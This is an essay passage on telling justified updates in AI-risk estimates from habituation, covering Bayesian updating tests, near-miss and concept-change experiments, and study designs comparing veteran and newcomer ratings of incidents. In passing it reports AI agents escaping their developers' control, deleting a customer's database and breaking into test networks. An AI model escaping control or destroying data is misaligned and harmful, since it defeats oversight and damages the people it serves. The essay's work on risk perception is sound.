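Suppose the invented company has a threshold of this kind, so that high hazard only makes a difference once the agents pass a certain level of capability. Below that level, a quiet year has a probability of 0.95 whether hazard is high or low. If the agents are definitely below it, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.95 and a quiet year does not change the estimate. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they have passed it, a quiet year has a probability of 0.935 under high hazard, and the estimate should fall from 20 to 19.7 per cent.

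The danger may also build up gradually. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) treats an irreversible loss of control over AI as a hazard that rises with capability and accumulates over time. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the probability of losing control that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 per cent. The paper cites a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the probability of catastrophe during full-speed AI development is 75 per cent, equivalent to a cumulative hazard of 1.386.

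If only 2 per cent of this hazard had built up so far (an invented share), the chance of having seen no catastrophe yet would be 97 per cent even if the 75 per cent figure were correct. Someone who began by thinking that figure and zero risk equally likely would have lowered their probability that the 75 per cent figure was correct from 50 to 49.3 per cent.

People who are worried about AI can abuse this argument by always putting the threshold just above the newest model. The both-outcomes test applies to them too. If they would cite trouble among today's models as evidence of danger, they have to count the absence of trouble as some evidence against it.

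El Louadi replies to the threshold argument that AI performance has improved smoothly with computing power, without a sudden take-off. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which takes the risks much more seriously, also assumes "approximate continuity", citing evidence that ordinary scaling tends not to produce large jumps in general capability. If that is right, models a little below the dangerous level should already be causing milder problems of the same kind, so an absence of such problems would be informative. How informative depends on whether the milder problems would come first. Smooth progress in capability does not guarantee smooth progress in harm, because a model that improves gradually can still go from failing at a particular harmful task to succeeding at it in a single step.

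If a period without incidents is a reason to lower a risk estimate, an incident is a reason to raise it. Anyone who lowered their estimate because no AI agents had escaped their developers' control by November 2025 was committed to raising it after OpenAI's agents escaped the following July, unless they had said beforehand that an escape of that kind wouldn't count.

### Applying the rule to real people

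The theorem assumes a complete and consistent set of probabilities, which real people don't have. Carlsmith imagines someone pressed for the probability that the next American president will be a potato. They say 1 in 10^50, and a moment later 1 in 10^40. The second answer is ten billion times the first, so by the 1-in-x limit they should have thought there was at most a one-in-ten-billion chance of ever giving it. They made up both numbers because someone insisted on an answer, so the jump doesn't show that they reasoned badly about the question.

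This is a good reason not to make much of small discrepancies or very small probabilities. It matters less for the both-outcomes test, which only requires knowing which way an estimate would move. Someone who can't say whether an escape would move their estimate to 30 or 60 per cent can usually say whether the estimate would go up or down.

People also change their minds by thinking, without any new evidence. The theorem does not cover this, because it assumes the person has already worked out everything that follows from what they know. *Understanding Eliezer's "Any Fact Would Move Me in the Same Direction"* discusses someone who realizes that almost anything they could learn about a subject would push them the same way. Their present estimate is then wrong and should move at once. A commenter gives the everyday example of the planning fallacy, in which people expect some setback on every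 project but make their schedules as if there will be none.

An observer might likewise realize, while reading about an escape, that the company's containment was better designed than they had thought. This is a legitimate reason to lower the estimate, even though they could have worked it out earlier. But they should ask whether they would have accepted the same argument after a quiet year. If such arguments occur to them only after bad news, and always make the news seem less bad, motivated decline is a more likely explanation than careful thought.

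In 2021 Carlsmith put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 per cent, and soon afterwards he more than doubled it. By his own limit, he should have given a rise that large less than an even chance of happening. He had noticed that he also gave a 65 per cent chance to the relevant kind of advanced AI being built by 2070, so his 5 per cent implied being about 92 per cent confident of survival if such systems were built. He did not expect to feel nearly that confident when he saw them. He now thinks his original estimate was wrong, and that admitting this is better than defending an old estimate to look consistent.

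The same goes for someone who said 50 per cent in a panic and later decides on 10. But anybody can call a fall a correction. A real correction should come with an explanation of what was wrong with the earlier reasoning, as Carlsmith's did, and over the years a person's corrections should go in both directions.

People who can foresee their own habituation face a different problem. The philosophical principle called Reflection holds that a person's probability should equal the one they expect to have later. Van Fraassen (1995), who proposed it, acknowledges that critics mostly answered with versions of the story of Ulysses, who knew in advance that he would lose his judgment when he heard the sirens. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, accordingly restricts the principle to people who are certain that they will respond to true evidence as probability theory requires.

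A safety researcher might put the risk at 20 per cent and expect to say 5 per cent in three years merely because the alarms will have become routine. On Briggs's version, this expectation is no reason to go down to 5 per cent now, because the average in the theorem is over the estimates that the evidence would justify, not the ones the researcher will actually give. The researcher can write down today how far incidents over the next three years should move the estimate, then check the later estimate against that record.

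## Statistical tests on a series of risk estimates

Anyone who writes down a risk estimate every few months ends up with a series of probabilities. A statistician can test the series without knowing whether the danger is real or what evidence the person saw. The test that Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, propose rests on the idea that people who change their minds for good reasons should, on average, become more certain as they do so. It uses three quantities:

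movement = the sum of (new estimate − old estimate)²

uncertainty = p(1 − p)

uncertainty reduction = uncertainty at the start − uncertainty at the end

Uncertainty is 0.25 when the estimate is 50 per cent and zero when it is 0 or 100 per cent. For a Bayesian, meaning someone who starts from the right probability and updates it by Bayes' rule, expected movement equals expected uncertainty reduction over any period. When an estimate changes from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction is (2p − 1)(p − q). This averages zero because, by conservation of expected evidence, q equals p on average.

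Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads. The estimate starts at 25 per cent. If the first toss is tails, it drops to zero and stays there, a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50 per cent and then goes to 0 or 100 per cent, a movement of 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the uncertainty at the start (0.25 × 0.75).

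If someone's estimate of an AI catastrophe falls smoothly from 40 per cent to 35, 30, 25 and 20, each change contributes 0.05², so total movement is only 0.01. Uncertainty falls from 0.24 to 0.16, a reduction of 0.08. This person has become much more confident in small steps, as we might expect of someone who was going to end up calmer whatever happened.

### Why one series is not enough

Augenblick and Rabin show that a single series of small changes can never justify rejecting the hypothesis of rational updating. They imagine a politician who will lose an election after any gaffe. Each day without a gaffe slightly raises the politician's estimated chance of winning, so if none comes, the estimate creeps up to 100 per cent with almost no movement.

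The smooth decline could have arisen in the same way. If each year had a 6 to 8 per cent chance of an event that would have raised the estimate straight to 100 per cent, a perfect Bayesian's estimate would have had a 75 per cent chance of falling from 40 to 20 per cent in exactly those steps. The missing movement is the jump to 100 per cent in the other 25 per cent of cases, which can't be seen in this one series.

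A single series can, however, fail the test by moving too much. If a calibrated person starts at 50 per cent, their expected movement can't exceed 0.25, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that a total above about 2.07 has less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Thirteen swings between 30 and 70 per cent would exceed that total. The test is therefore much better at detecting erratic updating than complacency in a single person.

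To detect too little movement, a researcher needs many series. The main test averages the difference between movement and uncertainty reduction across all recorded changes, then checks whether the average is further from zero than chance would explain. Augenblick and Rabin recommend the test, based on simulations, only when total movement is at least 3. Reaching that total would take 300 declines like the one above. Thirteen questions that start at 40 per cent and run until the answer is known should be about enough, because each has an expected movement of 0.24.

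The series also have to be reasonably independent, so 300 people reacting to the same quiet year would not count as 300 separate tests. Even with independent series, the test can miss a modest bias. When Augenblick and Rabin simulated people who gave slightly too little weight to new evidence, the test detected the bias 13 per cent of the time with 10 series and 63 per cent with 100.

### What the test has found

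The largest set of individual forecasts that Augenblick and Rabin examined came from a geopolitical forecasting project from 2011 to 2014, in which 3,408 people made 593,218 estimates about 291 events. The estimates moved 20 per cent more than their reduction in uncertainty warranted. Random reporting errors would have to be implausibly large to explain this excess. The tendency was also fairly stable, since among people who made more estimates than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

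Betting markets came much closer to equality. Across 286,257 sporting events on the exchange Betfair, prices moved 4.6 per cent too much, and only 1.2 per cent once Augenblick and Rabin removed the smallest trades.

They also work out which common biases would push the result each way. Suppose somebody puts the probability of a high hazard at 20 per cent and then sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, either for a high hazard or against it:

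| Way of updating | After reassuring evidence | After alarming evidence | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 5.9% | 50% | as warranted |
| Overreaction (too much weight on the new evidence) | 1.5% | 80% | too much |
| Base-rate neglect (too little weight on the earlier estimate) | 11.1% | 66.7% | too much |
| Underreaction (too little weight on the new evidence) | 11.1% | 33.3% | too little |
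| Confirmation bias (too much weight on the earlier estimate) | 1.5% | 20% | too little |

Confirmation bias is the most worrying of these when someone already thinks the risk is low. In this example, alarming evidence leaves their estimate unchanged, while reassuring evidence lowers it almost to zero.

The overall figures combine overreaction to weak evidence with underreaction to strong evidence. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports an experiment in which 500 people saw evidence of 16 different strengths. They treated the weakest evidence as if it were about twice as strong as it was, and gave strong evidence too little weight. Similarly, prices in betting and financial markets moved too much when the outcome was far off and each piece of news was weak evidence about it, and too little near the end. Betfair's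 near-equality is therefore partly the result of two errors cancelling out.

A weak reaction to one serious AI incident is poor evidence of habituation, because people also underreact to strong evidence in a laboratory task that they have no feelings about and have had no time to get used to.

### Drift toward a favoured answer

The expression (2p − 1)(p − q) is positive when an estimate moves toward 50 per cent and negative when it moves away. The movement test therefore detects a tendency to return to 50 per cent or to move away from it. It gives zero for every change that starts at exactly 50 per cent, even if a thousand people all go from 50 to 75.

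Habituation to danger should pull estimates down from wherever they start. A habituated person might give reassuring evidence its full weight but respond to alarming evidence like the underreactor in the table. If they start at 20 per cent, their average estimate after the next piece of evidence is 14.7 per cent, which is further from 50, so the test registers too little movement. If they start at 80, the average is 76.4, which is closer to 50, so the test registers too much. A researcher who pooled worried and unworried people could find that the two results largely cancel, even though everyone in the sample has the same bias.

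Augenblick and Rabin describe two tests that suit this problem better. The simpler one checks whether the average change is zero. The other, which they suggest for motivated beliefs, replaces (2p − 1) with (p − p*), where p* is the answer people are suspected of favouring. If p* is zero, the smooth decline from 40 to 20 per cent scores 0.065, while a Bayesian would score zero on average. The researcher has to decide in advance which answer people would like to be true, and with AI that isn't always obvious. Someone who works at an AI company may want the risk to be small, but someone who has warned about it for ten years may not want to have been wrong.

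Tests for drift also need to include cases where the feared event happened. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, an analysis of the forecasting site Metaculus, gives the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days and estimating the chance of at least one zero. In the 35 per cent of games without a zero, the estimate falls every day, from about 65 per cent to zero per cent. A test on only those games would find a strong downward drift even though the estimates were rational. Every existing series of estimates of AI catastrophe is selected in the same way, because no such catastrophe has happened.

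The analysis itself used another test, which checks whether yesterday's change predicts today's. Across about 1,000 questions on many subjects, a rise was slightly more likely to be followed by a fall, apparently because of noise on questions with few forecasters. On the busiest questions, changes were slightly more likely to continue in the same direction the next day, but this effect was gone after two days. The test is useful when people overreact and then correct themselves. If somebody's estimate jumps from 20 to 60 per cent after an AI agent escapes and is back at 35 a month later, the jump may have been a mistake that the fall corrected.

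None of these tests can detect people who have stopped paying attention. Augenblick and Rabin point out that someone who ignores a piece of evidence produces the same series as a Bayesian who never received it. A person who no longer reads about AI incidents could report 10 per cent every month for three years and still pass, because the series would show no movement and no reduction in uncertainty.

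### How often an estimate of AI risk should move

A flat series is still suspicious if a well-informed person's estimate should have moved more over the same period. Thomas Kwa's *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* tries to work out how much movement to expect. Suppose an estimate of AI catastrophe starts at 50 per cent and goes up or down by one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0 or 100. The variance of the outcome is 0.25 at the start, and each step reduces it by an average of 0.01², or 0.0001, so it takes 2,500 steps on average. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, the estimate should change four or five times a week. Starting from 20 per cent, it takes 1,600 steps on average.

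Kwa doesn't expect evidence to arrive that evenly, and thinks an ideal market price would move by a point in perhaps half the weeks. He points out that evidence about a single new model arrives over many months, as its developer publishes test results, people start using it, others find ways to get more out of it, and researchers study whether they can control it.

A commenter, Lawrence, replies that the answer depends almost entirely on when the evidence arrives. If steps were ten points instead of one, it would take only 25. Or suppose somebody gives a catastrophe a 50 per cent chance, spread evenly over the next ten years, and expects no warning signs. Each quiet week should lower their estimate by about a tenth of a point on average, and they should never change it by more than one point unless the catastrophe happens. Over ten quiet years, their total movement would be less than 0.001.

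The two later agreed in a joint statement that some models of each kind are reasonable. They think Lawrence's no-warning model almost never fits a sufficiently smart observer, but Lawrence remained unsure whether most people should make frequent small changes. They also advise against trying to change an estimate by one point every week, because fixating on individual news stories is a bad way to forecast.

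The disagreement is about whether AI gives warnings, and people's estimates should be consistent with their answer. Somebody who says that today's models are strong evidence about future danger should have an estimate that moves noticeably in both directions. If it only declines gradually, they are behaving as though they held Lawrence's model, and should explain why they learned so little from the intervening news. The same arithmetic can also show somebody that their estimate moves too much. One reader noticed their estimate moving by five points every one to three weeks, and calculated that about ten such changes a year would be normal.

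### When everyone starts from the same mistake

Even if a researcher collected enough series to find that estimates of AI risk had drifted down across the whole population, this wouldn't show that people had reasoned badly, because the tests assume that people started from the right probability.

Suppose everyone gives a high hazard a 40 per cent chance when the right figure is 20, and each person then sees one piece of evidence of the kind in the table. Those who see alarming evidence should go up to 72.7 per cent, and those who see reassuring evidence should go down to 14.3. These estimates average 40 per cent when weighted by how likely people think each kind of evidence is. But alarming evidence is rarer than they think, so their average estimate will fall to 33 per cent. Everyone has followed Bayes' rule, and an outsider who knew the right figure could have predicted the fall.

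Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) find in *Learning About the Long Run* that such a mistake can last for decades. They studied professional forecasts of the interest rate on three-month US Treasury bills from 1981 to 2019. Forecasts for four quarters ahead were 0.7 percentage points too high on average, and each error tended to be in the same direction as the one before. Economists have often taken this kind of pattern as a sign of irrationality.

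Farmer and colleagues simulated forecasters who always used Bayes' rule. These forecasters knew that interest rates have a temporary part and a lasting part, but had to learn how much each contributed. They started in 1951 believing that lasting changes were probably small, which was reasonable after a long history of stable rates under the gold and silver standards. Rates then rose and fell far more than that history suggested, and the simulated forecasters made the same kinds of error as the real ones.

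To check that the starting belief was responsible, Farmer and colleagues also simulated interest rates from a known process. Forecasters who began by expecting too little persistence made the familiar errors, those who began by expecting too much made the opposite ones, and those who began with the right expectation made neither. Even after 70 years of data, forecasters who had started with the wrong expectation were still far from the truth. People can learn little from quarterly changes about where rates will settle in the long run. They learn much faster when a pattern keeps repeating, as the weather does every year.

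Forecasting long-run AI risk looks more like forecasting interest rates than forecasting the weather. If many people formed their first estimate in the same few months of 2023, after reading the same arguments, they may all have started too high or all too low, and could spend years correcting the mistake. Their estimates would drift in a way that someone who knew the true risk could predict but they could not. On a graph, this drift could look the same as people getting used to the danger.

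### Applications to AI

Nobody seems to have published any of these tests on people's estimates of AI risk. The nearest work applies them to language models. In *Martingale Score* (2025), He, Shirado and colleagues had models such as GPT-4o reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions and reviews of academic papers. A second model rated how strongly each one leaned toward an answer at the start and end of its reasoning. If the models were updating properly, the starting belief should not have predicted the change. He and colleagues found that it usually did, and that beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. Where the right answer was known, forecasts tended to be less accurate when this entrenchment was greater. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applies the movement test to a language model's beliefs during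 biochemical search tasks.

*a visualization of changing agi timelines* charts repeated predictions by named experts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive. Most of the experts moved their dates earlier in 2023 and 2024. These predictions are hard to use in a test of people's updating because they are dates rather than probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values can be likely for some Bayesian unless we also know how uncertain the person was. The experts gave their uncertainty in different forms, and the chart's compiler had to guess some of the ranges. Forecasting panels that repeatedly ask the same people for the probability of the same AI events would be a better source, provided enough of their questions are eventually resolved.

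## Experiments on how repeated exposure changes judgments of danger

When people's estimates of a real-world risk fall, the risk itself may have fallen. Experimenters can rule this out by setting the level of danger and keeping it constant, so that any change in people's judgments must have another cause. Psychologists and management researchers have done this with hurricanes, coloured dots and threatening faces, and some participants became more alarmed.

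### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could well have ended in disaster but, by luck, didn't. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and rated both quite differently from the one who failed. NASA had likewise treated flights that came back with burned O-rings roughly as successes.

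Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants saw data on past failures and chose between a safer and a riskier option. Those who also read a paragraph about earlier near misses were more inclined to choose the riskier option than those who did not.

Taking more risk after a lucky escape could have been sensible if people were unsure of the chance of failure. Suppose it is either 10 or 40 per cent, and both are equally likely, for an average of 25 per cent. The chance of surviving is 90 per cent in the first case and 60 per cent in the second, so one survival makes the lower figure more likely and the average should fall to 22 per cent. But if people already know that the chance of failure is 25 per cent, they learn nothing about it from a lucky escape and should choose as before.

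Dillon and Tinsley distinguished the risk people feel from the statistical risk they calculate. If the near-miss group had been updating, their estimate of the probability of failure should have fallen, and that fall should have explained their choices. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate. They suggest that feelings of risk come from association and probabilities from applying rules, so a run of good outcomes can make people feel safer without changing the probability they estimate. Some participants may have updated as well.

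Similarly, a manager at an AI company could put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent every year and still approve a riskier release each time, because 10 per cent no longer feels like much.

Dillon writes in Crisis Response Journal that each near miss has "some plasticity in interpretation", since people can take it as a sign that the threat is serious or that it is irrelevant. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, asked people how they would respond to a hurricane threat. Those who had read about an earlier, harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves than those who had read nothing and those who had read about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. Participants' general willingness to take risks was the same in all groups, but the harmless near miss made them more optimistic, and this optimism accounted for the difference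 in their decisions.

An earlier paper by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin also traces the error to how people interpret near misses. According to its abstract, quoted by Schneier (2015) in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, people underestimate the danger when they see near misses as "disasters that did not occur". An AI company encourages this interpretation when it reports an agent's escape by saying "our monitors caught the agent". It might avoid this by listing what the agent had already copied or damaged.

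The hurricane experiments used imaginary storms, and people may behave differently when their own house is at stake. They also gave participants only one piece of near-miss information, so they don't show a response weakening with repetition. They do show that a harmless outcome can reassure people more than it should. If every harmless outcome had this effect, it would make habituation worse.

Outside the laboratory, near misses sometimes go with greater concern. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, reports that 106 of them had had a near miss on a farm in the past year. The share of these students with higher perceived risk ranged from 78 per cent for the risk from livestock to 91 per cent for general risks to themselves. This may not contradict Dillon and Tinsley, because the possible consequences of a near miss such as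 almost being crushed by a bull are obvious. The students may also have worked on more dangerous farms, or the cautious ones may have noticed more near misses. A survey can't separate these explanations the way an experiment with random assignment can.

### When examples of danger become rarer

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) gives a reason why people might not relax if AI incidents became rarer. In the first of its seven studies, 22 Harvard students (21 in the analysis, after one had a medical problem during the session) looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and said whether each was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. After 200 dots, blue dots became rarer for some of the students. By the end, those students were calling dots blue that they would have called purple at the start.

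The effect persisted when researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or paid them for consistency. It also appeared when the change was sudden. With 800 computer-generated faces, people began to see neutral faces as threatening once threatening ones had become rare. In the last study, participants acted as reviewers of 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals became scarce, they rejected more of the ethically ambiguous ones.

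The standard becomes stricter as the problem shrinks, which is the opposite of getting used to danger. The effect also works in reverse. When Levari and colleagues made blue dots more common in their fifth study, participants became less likely to call a given dot blue.

Suppose people judge the same borderline report twice, a year apart, such as one in which a chatbot gives a partial answer to a dangerous question. The two effects make different predictions about the second judgment:

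| Explanation | If serious incidents have become a smaller share of what people see | If they have become a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed standard | Same judgment as before | Same judgment as before |
| Prevalence-induced concept change | More likely to call it serious | Less likely to call it serious |
| Habituation | No more alarmed than at first | Less alarmed, also by clear cases |

A growing share of serious incidents is therefore a poor test, because both effects would make people calmer about borderline reports. One way to separate them is to keep the share constant. Levari and colleagues did this with one group, whose members saw hundreds of dots or faces and judged the last ones just as they had judged the first, so repetition alone hadn't changed their standard. But calling a face threatening is not the same as being frightened by it, and any fear they felt could have worn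 off without affecting the label.

Another good test would be a case in which the number of incidents rises while their share falls, which could easily happen when AI use is growing fast. For example, a reviewer at an AI company might read 10,000 conversations a month, 100 of which contain a serious failure. A year later, the reviewer's team might read 100,000 a month, 500 of which contain one. If habituation is at work, a reviewer who reads more and more failures should become less alarmed by them. Concept change should make the same reviewer quicker to call a borderline conversation serious, because the share of failures has halved.

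Concept change can also keep concern level even though the danger has fallen, if people count milder and milder events as AI incidents while the serious ones disappear.

### The effect of finding out who was right

Studies of airport baggage screening and medical imaging had long found the opposite of Levari's result. When guns in bags or tumours in scans are rare, people miss more of them and become less willing to call an ambiguous shape a gun or a tumour. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, showed that the direction of the effect can depend on whether people find out if they were right.

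Sixty people took part online, and the analysis covered 51 of them. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and another 600 without it. In both sets, half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range, but only a tenth of the remaining 400 did. People began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue when they had no feedback, as in Levari's studies, but fewer when they had it.

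Lyu and colleagues propose that people without feedback notice only that they are saying "blue" less often and compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more careful about saying "blue". In a second experiment, with 48 people and shapes instead of colours, those who began with feedback kept their stricter standard for saying yes after the feedback stopped, and showed no widening of the category.

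A safety analyst who investigates every alert, and learns each time that it was nothing, is in something like the feedback condition, while most of the public is not. If serious incidents became rarer, the analyst might start to dismiss borderline cases while the public started to worry about them, even though neither group knew anything the other didn't. But Lyu and colleagues told people about their misses as well as their false alarms, whereas an analyst who wrongly dismisses an alert may never hear about it.

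The analyst's stricter requirement could still be calibrated. Suppose an ambiguous alert is equally likely to appear whether or not there is a real problem. It then has a 50 per cent chance of being real if half of all alerts are real, and a 10 per cent chance if a tenth are. Treating it less seriously in the second case is ordinary Bayesian reasoning, but it would be a mistake to forget that missing a real problem may be much worse than investigating ten false alerts.

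### Weather that people stopped mentioning

The laboratory studies take about an hour, but concern about AI changes over years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception of climate change*, studied changes over years. Their study was observational and relied on temperatures having changed by different amounts in different US counties and at different times of year. They used 2.18 billion Twitter posts by 12.8 million users from March 2014 to November 2016. For each county and week, they compared the number of posts about the weather with how far the temperature was from its 1981–1990 average, controlling for rain, cloud, humidity and the number of Twitter users.

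Unusual cold in a cold season made people talk about the weather, but in counties that had been unusually cold for more than five years in a row, it no longer did. Comment on unusual heat faded even sooner, though the estimates for heat are less precise. The pattern implied that people judge the weather against a moving baseline:

baseline this year = weighted average of the temperatures 2 to 8 years ago

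Moore and colleagues weighted each past year by how strongly its weather reduced comments about the current weather, and weather from two to four years earlier counted most. This adjustment is much faster than one that requires a new generation with different memories to grow up.

With a baseline like this, people respond to how fast conditions are changing and hardly notice how much they have changed in total. If a place warms by 0.05 degrees a year and the baseline is on average four years old, every year will seem 0.2 degrees warmer than normal, even after 60 years and 3 degrees of warming. When Moore and colleagues applied their baseline to high-emissions projections for the United States, 26 per cent of the years in this century were cooler than people would expect.

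Moore and colleagues tested whether people had stopped mentioning the cold because it no longer bothered them, for example because they had bought better coats. They measured the mood of posts that contained no weather words. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure, so the weather still affected people's mood after they had stopped remarking on it.

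This is nearly the reverse of Dillon and Tinsley's result, in which the feeling changed but probability estimates may not have. Here the feeling persisted while people commented less. It isn't a mistake to stop commenting on something one has come to expect, since even a perfectly calibrated person would find a fifth cold winter less surprising than the first. It would be a mistake to conclude from the lack of surprise that the climate hadn't changed, and there is some sign that people do this. In what they describe as an initial result, Moore and colleagues found that belief in climate change was related to how warm a county had been compared with the moving baseline, even after they allowed for the county's warming since the 1980s.

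Using social media in the same way for AI would also require a second measure. If each new report of an AI agent deleting somebody's files gets fewer posts than the last, people may have got used to such incidents, or they may have started keeping backups. Only a separate record of the damage would show which. The two-to-eight-year baseline shouldn't be applied to AI, because AI incidents don't recur every year as weather does. Moore and colleagues also studied only average temperatures, and point out that storms, floods and wildfires may be harder to get used to.

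### The same trend on two charts

If people overlook gradual change, presenting it differently may help them notice. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, tested this with 799 people. Some saw a town's temperatures over the years, and others saw whether its lake had frozen each winter. The two trends were equally strong, with the same correlation with time, according to *Informing the Boiling Frog*, an account of the research. But the people who saw the lake data thought climate change had affected the town more. They even thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen the temperatures. The results were similar with records from real lakes.

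Overall, the lake group's ratings were 0.40 standard deviations higher than the temperature group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.26 to 0.54. This effect is noticeable but far too small to eliminate indifference. If ratings followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the lake group would give a higher rating than one from the temperature group about 61 per cent of the time.

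Similarly, a chart of an AI model's average score on hacking tests might seem to show a gradual, unremarkable rise, while a list of the years in which any model broke into a test network might seem to show an abrupt change. Liu and colleagues' experiment can't show which kind of display gives a more accurate impression, because it compared two groups' ratings of "impact" with each other and had no correct rating to compare them with. The lake chart may have corrected a tendency to see too little change, or it may have made people see too much. Either way, the choice of chart can raise or lower concern without any change in the trend or any habituation.

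### Moving from the laboratory to AI

None of these studies repeatedly showed people AI errors or incident reports and measured how dangerous they thought AI was. An experiment that did so would need to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of information. Researchers could randomly assign people to read one report or ten, all describing equally severe incidents, and tell everyone beforehand how often such incidents occur and how much harm they do. The nine extra reports would then add little information about the risk. Everyone would then read the same new report, estimate the probability of serious harm, rate how worried they felt, and decide whether to let an AI agent handle something that mattered to them.

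If the second group felt less worried and took more risk but gave the same probability, repetition would have produced Dillon and Tinsley's pattern. If the probability fell as well, the researchers would have to check that people had understood the figures at the start. Ending with a different kind of incident for some participants would show whether they had got used to one kind of report or had become tired of reading.

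Even a clear result would show only that repetition can make people less concerned about AI, not that it explains a particular decline. Suppose a safety researcher has read 200 incident reports in three years and is calmer than before. In that time, the researcher has probably also seen monitoring improve, learned how most of the incidents ended and changed jobs. The experiment would hold these factors constant, so its result could only raise the prior odds that habituation explains the researcher's calm.

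A more informative test would be to give the researcher one of the early reports again, without its date, and compare their new judgment with the one they wrote down at the time. If they now call the incident minor and can point to something they have since learned about it, the change may be justified. If they can't, and a colleague who knows the same facts but has read only a few reports calls it serious, habituation becomes the better explanation.

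## Comparing veterans' and newcomers' judgments of the same incidents

In a *fresh-eyes comparison*, experienced and new observers rate the same incidents. The simplest version is to have a less experienced colleague judge a report that a veteran has already judged. If years of AI incidents have dulled the veterans' response, newcomers should rate the same incidents as more serious. A company could run the comparison in an afternoon without knowing how dangerous AI really is, but the result would be hard to interpret because the two groups differ in much more than the number of incidents they have seen.

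Suppose an AI agent deletes a customer's database. A long-serving member of the safety team rates the incident 3 out of 7 for seriousness, and somebody hired last month rates it 5. The veteran may know that the customer had a backup, or that the fault that caused the deletion is easy to fix. Veterans are also the people who chose to stay, so if the most worried employees tend to resign, those who remain will be calmer than the new hires even if nobody has become calmer.

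Veterans and newcomers also formed their ideas of normal behaviour in different periods. Someone who joined in 2021 started when language models could barely carry out a task on their own, while someone who joined in 2026 has never worked with models that couldn't hack. The newcomer could therefore be less alarmed than the veteran, which would hide any habituation in the veteran.

Even the effect of knowledge on concern is hard to predict. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and asked about "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising AI models that are more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew the term, 15 per cent agreed that "we can always just turn off the AI", against 41 per cent of those less familiar with it. This may be because worried people read more about safety. But if knowledge does tend to increase concern,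 veterans should find incidents more serious than newcomers do. If they instead find them less serious, the raw gap would understate how far the veterans' response has weakened.

### A design that separates the causes

A better study would start with undated descriptions of perhaps 40 incidents, some recent and some several years old, including some that the veterans had rated when they happened. Leaving out the dates makes it harder to excuse an incident as the kind of thing that used to happen, although the details will sometimes reveal its age. Everyone should see the same mixture of mild and serious cases, since Levari and colleagues' experiments with dots showed that changing the mixture can shift people's standards.

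Each point on the seven-point scale should stand for a stated amount of harm. Otherwise a veteran who has seen much worse might rate an incident lower than a newcomer does, even if both expect the same amount of harm from it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a severity scale anchored this way with 272 experts, but they rated types of risk rather than incidents.

Half the newcomers, chosen at random, would first receive a briefing on the technical facts, such as how the agent's containment worked and how often it had failed. Suppose the average ratings are 3.0 for veterans, 5.0 for newcomers without the briefing and 4.5 for newcomers with it (all invented):

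total gap = 5.0 − 3.0 = 2.0

explained by the briefing = 5.0 − 4.5 = 0.5

unexplained = 4.5 − 3.0 = 1.5

Habituation could explain the remaining 1.5 points, but so could selection, the period in which people started, or knowledge that the briefing missed. The next step is to check how the veterans rated the old incidents at the time. If they rated them 3.0 then as well, they haven't become calmer, and the gap probably comes from who stayed or when they joined. If they rated them 4.5 then and 3.0 now, their own judgment of those incidents has changed.

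To find out whether veterans changed their ratings because they learned something, researchers could ask them to write down why each incident deserves its current rating. They would then show these reasons, unsigned, to a new group of briefed newcomers.

| Veterans' ratings at the time | Newcomers' ratings after reading the veterans' reasons | Likeliest explanation of the remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
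| 3.0 | Not needed | Selection or starting period |
| 4.5 | About 3.0 | Knowledge that the briefing missed |
| 4.5 | About 4.5 | Habituation or motivated decline |

Newcomers might accept any explanation that sounds confident, so another group of newcomers should read equally confident explanations that are irrelevant to the danger. An experienced engineer may also recognize a harmless fault without being able to say how, and would then look habituated in this table.

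Motivated decline and habituation would lead veterans to give the same ratings to their own company's incidents, but their ratings of other companies' incidents should differ. Veterans who want their employer's products to be safe have little reason to be lenient about a rival's, while those who have got used to agents ignoring instructions should be calm about both. Including unfamiliar kinds of incident would also help, because habituation should weaken the response most to the kinds veterans have seen most often. If veterans rate every incident two points lower than newcomers do, including incidents unlike any they have seen, they were probably calmer to begin with.

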